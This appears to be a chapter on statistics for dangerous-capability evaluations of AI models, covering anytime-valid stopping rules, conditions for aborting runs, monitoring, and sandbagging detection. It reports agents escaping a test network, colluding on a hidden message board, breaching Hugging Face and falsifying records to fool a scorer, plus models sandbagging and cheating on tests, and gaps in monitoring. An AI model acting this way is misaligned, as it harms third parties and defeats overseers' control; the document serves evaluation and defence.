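AI evaluators often can't check results on a planned schedule, because a developer may deliver a new checkpoint halfway through or an incident may end the test early. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) calls a test anytime valid if its false-alarm rate stays within the limit no matter when or why the evaluators stop.

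Such tests usually rely on e-values, which are measures of evidence that can't be negative and that average at most 1 if there is no danger. An e-value is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, against the claim that the model succeeds at most 5% of the time. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so evaluators can raise the alarm when the e-value reaches 20 and keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

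In the earlier example, each success multiplies the gambler's money by 0.20/0.05 = 4 and each failure multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. After two successes and eight failures, the gambler has about 4 dollars. That isn't enough for an alarm, but the evaluators can then add ten more runs, or stop because their budget has run out, without affecting the guarantee. To clear the model, they need a separate bet against the claim that the success rate is at least 20%. In this bet, each failure multiplies the money by 1.19 and each success divides it by 4, and a total of 10 dollars corresponds to a 10% miss rate. Fourteen straight failures bring the total to about 11 dollars, which is enough to clear the model.

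With e-values, evaluators who keep to a plan usually need somewhat more evidence than they would with a test built around that plan. E-values also don't correct for dependence between trials. The bet is fair only if each run has at most a 5% chance of success given everything that happened before it, which isn't true if the evaluators keep using a prompt that has already worked.

Researchers published several methods of this kind for language models in 2026. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses older models' results to predict which questions a new model will get right, and chooses the next question based on these predictions. It gives a range for the score that stays valid no matter when the evaluators stop. The method should be most useful for the large, harmless benchmarks at the start of a staged evaluation. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026)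 uses e-values to judge agents without an answer key, though its test on a coding agent is only a case study.

Wald's test and e-values can also be used to decide when a model has sampled enough answers to a question. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports that Wald's test works well in practice in that setting but its error guarantee doesn't hold, so the paper replaces it with a rule based on e-values. An evaluator could easily make the same mistake of using Wald's limits for a problem they don't fit. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, also says that reliable early stopping needs a valid sequential rule and that the savings depend on how hard the decision is.

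### What a clean record proves

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about 30 attempts this is close to 3/n.

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
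| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The fourteen straight failures that clear a model in Wald's test are just enough to rule out a success rate of 20%. Showing that the rate is as low as 5% would take 59 straight failures. Evaluators should therefore set p₁ at a rate they could not accept, because a cleared model's true rate may well be only slightly below it.

Even a bound of 3% may be too high if an attacker can try hundreds of times. For much rarer behaviour, evaluators need the forecasting methods described earlier.

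The bounds also get weaker when evaluators want several to hold at once. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a paper on deciding when to restart a stuck agent, handles this by dividing the permitted chance of error among all the comparisons. Applied to ten dangerous tasks, the method allows each bound a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%, so a hundred clean runs on each task bound its success rate at 5.2% instead of 3%. If the hundred runs are instead ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and correlation makes them worth only 18 independent runs, the bound on the average success rate is about 15%, even with a 5% chance of error. Evaluators can't detect this correlation from a clean record, because when every attempt fails there is no variation from which to estimate it.

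### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI's first report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), found that the model completed the 32-step corporate network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a later checkpoint and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The ranges below come from the exact binomial method and assume independent attempts.

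| Model | Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

These results do not establish that the later checkpoint is better at this attack. If the two checkpoints were equally able, chance would split their nine total successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference in success rate runs from roughly 12 percentage points worse for the later checkpoint to 60 points better. AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%.

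The later checkpoint was probably better than the earlier one, but the case for this depends on more than the change from 3 to 6. The later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range, which the earlier one had never done. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the later version as much stronger and the earlier one as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability.

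At a gate, evaluators mainly need to know whether either checkpoint is over the limit. In the Wald test example, three successes and seven failures bring the total to 2.96, just over the upper limit of 2.89, whatever order they come in. The test would already have stopped and classed the earlier checkpoint as dangerous. The gambler would also have passed 20 dollars and raised the alarm, unless the third success came on the tenth run. The gambler would then have only 19 dollars, and the freedom to stop at any time would have required at least one more run.

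On Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI described in December 2026, the difference between models is clear without statistics. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with one more cut short by an infrastructure problem. Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% lower bound of 78% on the success rate. For GPT-6 Astra, the bound is 76% if AISI excludes the interrupted run and 66% if it counts the run as a failure, so evaluators should decide how to treat interrupted runs before any happen.

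Wald's test would have stopped after three successes. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. Stopping after three runs would therefore have saved around $1,500 and 135 hours of attacks. But three successes show only that the success rate is above 37%. The other nine runs were useful for estimating how reliable the attack is, but not for deciding whether the model is dangerous.

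An interval does not account for a mistake that affects every run. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The 78% therefore applies to an attacker who starts with that access, and more runs of the same set-up would not have shown how often the models would succeed from the intended starting point. Repeated runs on one range also provide little information about other networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open and closed models, treats the range results as weaker evidence than the results from its collection of short tasks because it has so few ranges.

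### How late a set of tests detects a crossed threshold

A stopping rule controls the chance of a miss on one task. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a whole set of tests, applied to a system that is steadily becoming more dangerous. They put danger on a single scale and assume that a system always fails tests above its true level, y. The tests below that level detect what it can do at a rate r, which may differ along the scale. If r is constant, the chance that the tests reveal that the system has crossed a threshold T is

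1 − e^(−r(y − T)).

This is zero at the threshold and rises as the system moves past it. Suppose the threshold is 80 and r is 0.1 per point.

| True level | Chance that the tests show it is over 80 |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0% |
| 85 | 39% |
| 90 | 63% |
| 100 | 86% |

Evaluators would not have a 90% chance of detecting the crossing until the true level reached 103, which is 23 points above the capability threshold. On average, the most dangerous ability they found would be about 10 points below the true level. Doubling r would halve both the 23-point delay and the 10-point gap. These shortfalls are another reason to set the alert level well below the capability threshold.

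Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near a model's current level of ability and tests for much more severe dangers. If evaluators build only the nearby tests, a model that improves faster than expected can surpass them all without evaluators knowing by how much. A few tests for severe dangers limit how long this can go unnoticed. The recommendation rests on a theoretical model, and real dangers don't fall on a single scale. Nobody has good estimates of r either, although evaluators could get a rough one by planting known abilities in an AI model and counting how many their tests find.

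## Setting conditions for aborting a run in progress

A gate controls only what happens between runs. A single run can last for days, so evaluators who check only at the gate may learn of a dangerous action long after it took effect. For example, if an agent leaves its test network six hours into a five-day run, they may not find out until the next gate, 114 hours later.

Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports the view of Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, that a judgement made at the start of a long test isn't enough. The task creates new risks as it goes on, and after each change evaluators should ask again what the model can do, which tools it may use and whether to continue. But they can't confer every time an agent finds a new file, so they have to decide beforehand which events will stop the run.

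Stopping prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to shut down < time until irreversible harm.

One of Anthropic's models put harmful code on a public registry, where it stayed for only about an hour. If evaluators had taken 30 minutes to notice the code and another 30 to decide whether to abort the run, they would hardly have shortened that time.

### Five reasons to stop a run

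The time limits in this table are suggestions for a test of dangerous cyber skills. Evaluators with less at stake can allow more time.

| Condition | Observable trigger | Time limit | Who stops the run | State to return to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action outside the authorised scope | The agent tries to use a machine or account that is not on a written list | 15 minutes | On-call engineer | Rebuilt machines with new passwords |
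| Contact with an outside system | Any traffic leaves the test network | Seconds | A program, automatically | A sealed network, with the old machines kept as evidence |
| Loss of monitoring | The monitor misses two regular check-in signals in a row | 5 minutes | A program, automatically | The last state with complete logs |
| Result far outside the predicted interval | The running score passes a limit written before the run | 1 hour | Lead evaluator | The paused run, until a review explains the score |
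| Fault in the test | A missing file, a broken tool or an impossible task | 1 hour, or at once if the agent starts probing its surroundings | Any evaluator | A clean start without the faulty task |

The table names the person who has to act, but anyone who sees a problem should be free to stop the run, as with the "knock it off" call in flight tests. Restarting should require approval from someone who isn't waiting for the results.

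Loss of monitoring is a reason to stop a run even when nothing seems wrong, because a broken monitor produces no alerts whether or not the agent is behaving well. A fault in the test can be a safety problem as well as a data-quality problem. If the fault makes the task impossible, the agent can succeed only by cheating, and a more persistent agent may go further in trying to do so.

### Stopping on an unexpectedly good result

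Evaluators are probably least inclined to stop a run when the model is scoring well. But a surprisingly high score may mean that the model is much more capable than they assumed when they chose the containment measures. It may also mean that the model has found a way to cheat, perhaps by accessing something it shouldn't.

Suppose the predicted interval is again 32 to 58, and the model attempts the tasks in random order. It solves 18 of the first 20. Even if its true success rate were 58%, it would do this well only about 0.2% of the time, so the evaluators have good reason to pause the run. A program that checks the score after every task needs one of the stricter limits for repeated checks.

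Success on a task that no model has ever solved is more suspicious still. Suppose agents solve such a task honestly once in a thousand attempts and cheat successfully once in a hundred. Among the attempts that pass, the share that cheated is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 91%.

Evaluators can pause a run that triggers this rule, read the record, and continue under stronger containment if the success is genuine. This takes a few hours and addresses the objection that the rule interrupts the runs evaluators most want to see, and would make the model look weaker if they discarded those runs.

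### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, not planned for release, that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products. The agents had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

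The trouble began in training. In May, some agents had tasks they couldn't complete because files were out of reach. They began leaving notes for one another in the shared service, and by 26 May some had used it to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at around that time. OpenAI then received three alerts:

| Date | What OpenAI found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning of its internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | Let the run continue |
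| 5 July | The shared service had crashed, and an intruder had administrator control of it | Rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by internal accounts | Investigated, and stopped the evaluation on 20 July |

Agents got back onto the internet early on 8 July through a different flaw. They found login credentials that users had accidentally made public, and between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and other weaknesses to break into Hugging Face's systems and copy private code.

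Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without outside help, KQED reports. On 16 July it announced the attack and said it had notified law enforcement, but it still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had collected. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the delay at a week.

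*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to be isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% joined. The agents were mainly looking for clues about the automated scorer, so that they could trick it into marking impossible tasks as passed.

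Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their account, but they say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

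### Which conditions were missing or failed

OpenAI's alarm for actions outside the authorised scope went off two weeks before the breach. The on-call staff correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym, then advised that the run did not need to stop. The explanation may have reassured them, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. With a written list of permitted targets, they would only have had to check whether OpenAI's internal network was on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

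Contact with an outside system did not stop the run. Agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July (UTC). The alert that led OpenAI to discover the breach came eleven and a half days later, and something other than that contact triggered it.

OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in these evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. A rule against running without them would have prevented the evaluation from starting. Even partial monitoring might have caught something, because more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. A reviewer who checked a random 5% of agents would have had a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of including at least one of them.

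Agents have also tampered with records. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts to fool the scorer. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its monitors. The two findings may concern different records, but they are a good reason to keep one log that the agent cannot access.

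None of the three alerts came from an unexpected score. A rule about faults in the test might have helped more, because no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks were 22% of the set but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Some may be very hard rather than impossible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they worked, so a time limit on each task would probably have reduced the danger, but with lower scores for models that need the time.

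The return to a safe state failed too. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticises OpenAI for patching the immediate flaws and resuming. The agents rebuilt their message board within days. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the first message board, and rebuilding a server couldn't remove what the model had learned. A clean restart would probably have required going back to an earlier checkpoint as well as rebuilding the server. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

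Evaluators can't stop a model quickly unless they know where every copy is running. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it had to shut down another checkpoint.

### The rules OpenAI adopted

Under rules announced in August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical security boundary may have been crossed, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rules, they would have needed evidence that it was safe to continue.

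Help Net Security reports that the rules first covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers (running a model rather than updating its weights). A test that uses 100,000 GPU-hours would need about 20,000 more for the monitors.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that, in its most advanced training runs, OpenAI checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever it summarises its earlier work, and is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. The 30 minutes allowed for an alert begin only when the activity reaches the monitoring system, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). If the check, the alert and the decision each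 take the full 30 minutes, the agent has 90 minutes before anyone pauses it.

The pause also depends on people responding to alerts. In October, OpenAI was still developing a safeguard that would pause a run automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Monitoring can also have gaps. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood tested the system as it stood in July and found that about 10% of the internal coding traffic it was supposed to monitor may have gone unreviewed.

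These monitors run alongside the agent, so they can't prevent the action that triggers them. Where a single action could do serious harm, a program has to review each action before the agent takes it. OpenAI has such a program for its coding product, and in preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs the company tested it on.

Stopping runs during training could teach a model to hide misbehaviour instead of avoiding it. If developers discarded every attempt that a monitor flagged, the model would learn only from the attempts that passed, including any misbehaviour the monitor had missed. OpenAI therefore leaves flagged attempts in the training data and does not change their rewards.

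### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the expanded monitoring, which OpenAI tested by replaying the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today, the monitors in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to intervene.

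The "escape" from which the replay counts is more likely to be the agents' breakout from their test machines on 9 July than their first contact with the internet. That contact came earlier, about 76 hours before Hugging Face's servers first disclosed data to the agents, according to OpenAI's timeline. If so, a simple rule against outside traffic could have stopped the run more than a day before the new monitors would have raised the alarm.

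A replay of a known case is weak evidence about the next one. OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the replay partly tests whether the monitors detect what their designers had already seen. Even if the trial is fair, one success in one trial gives a 95% lower bound of 5% on the detection rate. The replay also doesn't show how often the monitors raise false alarms, or whether responders would have acted on an alert, since on 27 June they had one and let the run continue.

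OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody outside the company has published a validation. OpenAI also uses simulated attacks and invented transcripts, but has not published detection rates for them. A stronger test would use incidents the monitors' designers had never seen. Later models may also be harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's warning that it could lose much of its confidence in its current monitors if the trend seen in GPT-6 Astra continues.

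An incident in September is better evidence, because it happened in live training. A model exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning. Accounts differ on the date, but The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports an 11-day training pause that ended on 1 October, which points to about 20 September.

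Eighteen minutes is far better than eleven and a half days, but the model had already reached the internet when the monitors noticed, and an agent can send a lot of data in 18 minutes. We can also infer little from one caught escape about how many the monitors miss, because nobody can count escapes that went unnoticed.

### The cost of false alarms

If a developer does 10,000 runs a day and its monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor will wrongly interrupt about ten runs a day. If real incidents are as common as in Anthropic's review, at one run in 23,500, the developer would have one every two or three days. Even if the monitor caught every one, only about 4% of its alarms would be real, and responders who have dismissed twenty false alarms in a row may not check the next alarm carefully.

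Longer runs are more likely to be interrupted by a false alarm. A monitor that checks an agent every 30 minutes for five days makes 240 checks. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, false alarms would interrupt about 21% of these runs (1 − 0.999²⁴⁰).

Developers can reduce false alarms by checking in layers, as OpenAI does for much of its traffic. Classifiers that use little compute flag anything suspicious, a model reviews what they flag, and an investigating agent looks into the remaining cases. If these layers flag 5%, then 10%, then 20% of the harmless runs they see, the final false-alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.1%. But each layer can also miss real incidents. If each catches 95% of those it sees, and their mistakes are independent, all three together catch only 86%. OpenAI tries to limit this by also sending the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that its classifiers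 did not flag.

Less sensitive triggers are tempting because they let more runs finish, but they also miss more real incidents. Suppose a change cuts false alarms from ten a day to five but raises the share of real incidents missed from 5% to 15%. At the incident rate in Anthropic's review, the developer would miss an incident every 16 days instead of every 47. The team would notice the five extra runs finishing each day, but nobody would notice the extra missed incidents until an outsider reported the damage.

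False alarms have already led OpenAI to limit how it responds to alerts. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can trigger a page at any hour. Alerts from other traffic wait for working hours, and paging is turned off for internal coding traffic. An alert raised at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. That is about twice the 30 hours of warning in the replay, and the Hugging Face breach began on a Saturday.

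Evaluators can reduce this pressure by losing less time to each interruption. If a false alarm forces them to restart a 15-hour run, they lose seven or eight hours of work on average, so ten false alarms a day waste about 75 hours. If they can pause the run for 30 minutes and resume it, ten false alarms waste five hours. They can also respond differently to different triggers. Traffic leaving a sealed network should almost never be innocent, so that trigger can stay strict and automatic, while a suspicious line in an agent's reasoning can lead to a pause and a review. Evaluators should change a trigger only after the run is over, and with the same approval they need to change a gate, because a team with a deadline and a paused run will usually find a reason to call the alarm false.

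## Checking that the measured score reflects what the system can do

A run can finish without an alarm and still produce a misleading score. A score that is too low lets a model continue to the next stage when it should have been stopped, while one that is too high delays a harmless model. The score may be misleading because the evaluators used poor prompts or tools, or because the model refused some tasks or held back when it recognised a test. The tasks may also be broken, or too easy to show what a strong model can do.

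In the earlier example of a required skill, a capable model passed the test 90% of the time and an incapable one 40%, so a failure cut the chance that the model had the dangerous ability from 20% to 4%. If poor prompting or deliberate underperformance lowers the capable model's pass rate to 40% also, a failure leaves that chance at 20%.

### What better elicitation adds

In 2024, a set of security tests found that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Barnett and Thiergart recount that other researchers then put better software around the same model, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. That gain is larger than any reasonable safety buffer would have covered.

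According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first tries a model on a small practice set, where it chooses the agent software and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Because the two sets are separate, METR doesn't tune the software to the tasks that count toward the score. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

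More attempts help less than a simple calculation implies. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks are even bets, a single attempt at each task gives a score of 50%. Counting a task as solved if any of six attempts succeeds gives

1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5⁶) ≈ 66%.

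If the system had a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would be expected to solve about 98% of the tasks within six attempts. But six failures on a task don't show that an attacker would also fail with hundreds of attempts.

A model can also fail because it runs out of inference compute, so METR checks whether each model had a large enough token budget. Evaluators can rerun the attempts that hit the limit with twice the budget. If 20 of 100 attempts hit the limit and 5 of those succeed on the rerun, the score rises by 5 percentage points, and another doubling is probably worth trying.

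Fine-tuning can raise scores even when a model is not deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained models on a single correct example of a task. One non-sandbagging model gained 10 percentage points on graduate-level science questions, and another gained 10 on reasoning puzzles. Most models also rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, but only because the opponent always played the same moves, so a model could win by copying the example game. Evaluators should therefore measure the gain on tasks that a model can't solve by copying the example.

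### Estimating the gap that remains

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have elicited everything a model can do. Evaluators can still use their own progress to estimate roughly how much is left. Suppose a model scores 30 after one week of elicitation work, 38 after two and 44 after four. The first doubling of effort added 8 points and the second added 6. If each further doubling adds three quarters as much as the one before, another four weeks would add 4.5 points, and unlimited effort would add 18 in total. The measured score could therefore be well below what the model can do, even though the gains are shrinking.

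This extrapolation applies only to more work of the same kind, so it would not have predicted the jump from 5% to 71%, which came from a new approach. Evaluators can also plant known abilities in a model, as suggested earlier, and see how much of those abilities their usual methods recover.

The gap between a model's measured score and its real ability grows after the gate because users keep finding new ways to draw out its capabilities. A model that scores 45 with a gap of 10 points has a real ability of about 55. If users' discoveries add 3 points a month, it reaches a capability threshold of 80 in a little over eight months without further training. The elicitation allowance in the safety buffer should therefore cover the gap expected at the next test, and a gate decision needs an expiry date.

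Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators can have this advantage because they can fine-tune the model and test versions without safety training. They lose it if someone steals or publishes the weights.

### Models trained to hide an ability

*AI Sandbagging* defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. In its experiments, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were prompted to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping up their scores on tests of harmless ones. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) instead trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers can use the password to confirm that a model has the ability, then check whether a method recovers it without the password. A few good demonstrations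 were often enough to recover the ability. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

In a contest run by Taylor and colleagues, a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which ones were deliberately underperforming. Of the two that were, Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most of the tests, while Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles. Oak's "password" was the indentation in the text describing its tools. The red team also gave two of the honest models odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to attract suspicion.

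In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models, including one that was a padded copy of the small model it was using for comparison. It concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

Fine-tuning on one correct example fully recovered Cedar's hidden ability, and the blue team changed its mind about that model. The team still got only two of five answers right, partly because it ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking puzzle. Later analysis showed that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so much of the gain from training was not ability that Oak had been hiding.

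That extra gain makes it hard to say which models are sandbagging, but evaluators at a gate only need to know what the model can do. The score after fine-tuning is the safer estimate of that, whether the model was hiding the ability or had been badly prompted. The training does have to use the dangerous task itself, because training on one kind of task usually improved Cedar's scores on others but hardly helped with Oak. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can write a training demonstration of an attack that no human has thought of.

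The evidence from this contest is also limited, since Taylor and colleagues worked with ten models, including those in a practice round, and one blue team. They warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that developed their own reasons for underperforming.

### Resisting reinforcement learning

Evaluators who have no demonstrations can still use reinforcement learning, which requires only a way to score attempts, but the model has to make a good attempt before training can reward it. In a common version of the method, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing. With groups of eight, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has at least one success in 57% of groups, while a model that keeps its success rate down to 0.1%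 has one in fewer than 1% of groups.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, showed that a model can be trained to underperform when it detects an evaluation. They trained the open model Qwen3-14B to write subtly faulty code whenever a task loaded Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation software. The model passed about 65% of test cases without Inspect and 20% with it. Reinforcement learning left the score with Inspect almost unchanged in the most thoroughly trained version, but raised a lightly trained version to two or three times its initial score.

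Whether reinforcement learning raised a model's score depended more on how the model underperformed than on how consistently it did so. On multiple-choice biology questions, a model that tried to pick wrong answers rose from 25% to over 50% with training. A model that always aimed for the shortest answer did not improve, because its attempts at each question were nearly identical and training had no better attempts to reinforce. It is harder for a model to keep underperforming when it is trained on tests that award partial credit, since different attempts get different scores.

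Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from correct examples, reversed the underperformance quickly. It took 10 training steps on the biology questions and about 80 to 100 on the programming tasks. The programming examples came from a model less than a third the size of Qwen3-14B, so evaluators may not need a stronger model to write them. Jang and colleagues treat this result as a sanity check, since evaluators may have no complete examples of the task they care about.

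*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* examines whether training can stop a model from deliberately underperforming when evaluators can't fully check its work. On mathematics, science and competitive programming, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reliably recovered the hidden ability. MATS, a research training programme, reports that neither method was reliable alone. Without the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning almost always taught the models to exploit the scoring. Even the combination depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment, because otherwise it can do well in training and underperform again afterwards.

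Evaluators who have no examples can write the opening of the model's answer themselves. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that this recovers part of a hidden ability without training. The paper uses the partly recovered state as a stand-in for honest behaviour and compares it with the sandbagging state to find model components that may be responsible for the sandbagging.

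Another quick check is to make small random changes to the model's weights. An ordinary model gets steadily worse, but *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice and Kreer, 2024) found that a sandbagging model can improve, probably because the noise disrupts the underperformance before it damages the ability. Jang and colleagues also saw a temporary improvement in their models. Taylor and colleagues added noise to a model's internal activity instead and got ambiguous results. A score that rises with noise is a good reason to investigate, but a falling score doesn't rule out sandbagging.

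### When a model recognises the test

A model that holds back only in tests has to recognise them, and the clues can be as small as the name of the evaluation software in the first line of a program. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reportedly saw evaluation awareness rise from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. Measures of this kind usually count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test, so they miss cases where the model notices a test but doesn't write that down.

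A model might misbehave in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise the test and never when it does. If it recognised the test in 2% of runs, evaluators would measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%. If it recognised the test in 20.6% of runs, they would measure 7.9% and might credit better training for the improvement, although the model would behave the same as before in ordinary use.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use than it used to be. If the model has some reason to hide an ability, failing a capability test is also weaker evidence that it lacks that ability, but a genuine success is still just as strong evidence that it has it.

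Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Jang and colleagues told current models that they were in training and watched for deliberate underperformance. The models rarely underperformed to avoid being changed by training when they had little information. When they were also given a motive and an explicit strategy, Gemini 3.0 Pro lost up to 58 percentage points of accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 45. In another experiment, twelve models came across information about their training in files while working on virology questions. A judging model classed 17.9% of responses as attempts to avoid training updates when the files contained the least information, and 23.3% when they contained the most. Many models reasoned about the training without acting on it.

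Evaluators can run the same tasks with and without the obvious signs of a test to see whether those signs affect the score. If the two scores differ greatly, neither is safe to use until someone has explained the difference.

A fall in observed misbehaviour is hard to interpret. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment and sometimes cheated or concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that these problems were overt and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught them. It says it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer problems, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

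### Three results from one test

GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it had to pass. In June 2026, METR published the results under each way of counting these runs. The last column adds an invented gate that lets a model proceed if its 50% time horizon is below 24 hours.

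| How cheating runs count | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Decision at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Proceed |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Hold |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Hold |

An evaluator who chose the scoring rule after seeing these numbers would in effect be choosing the decision, so the rule has to be written down before the test starts.

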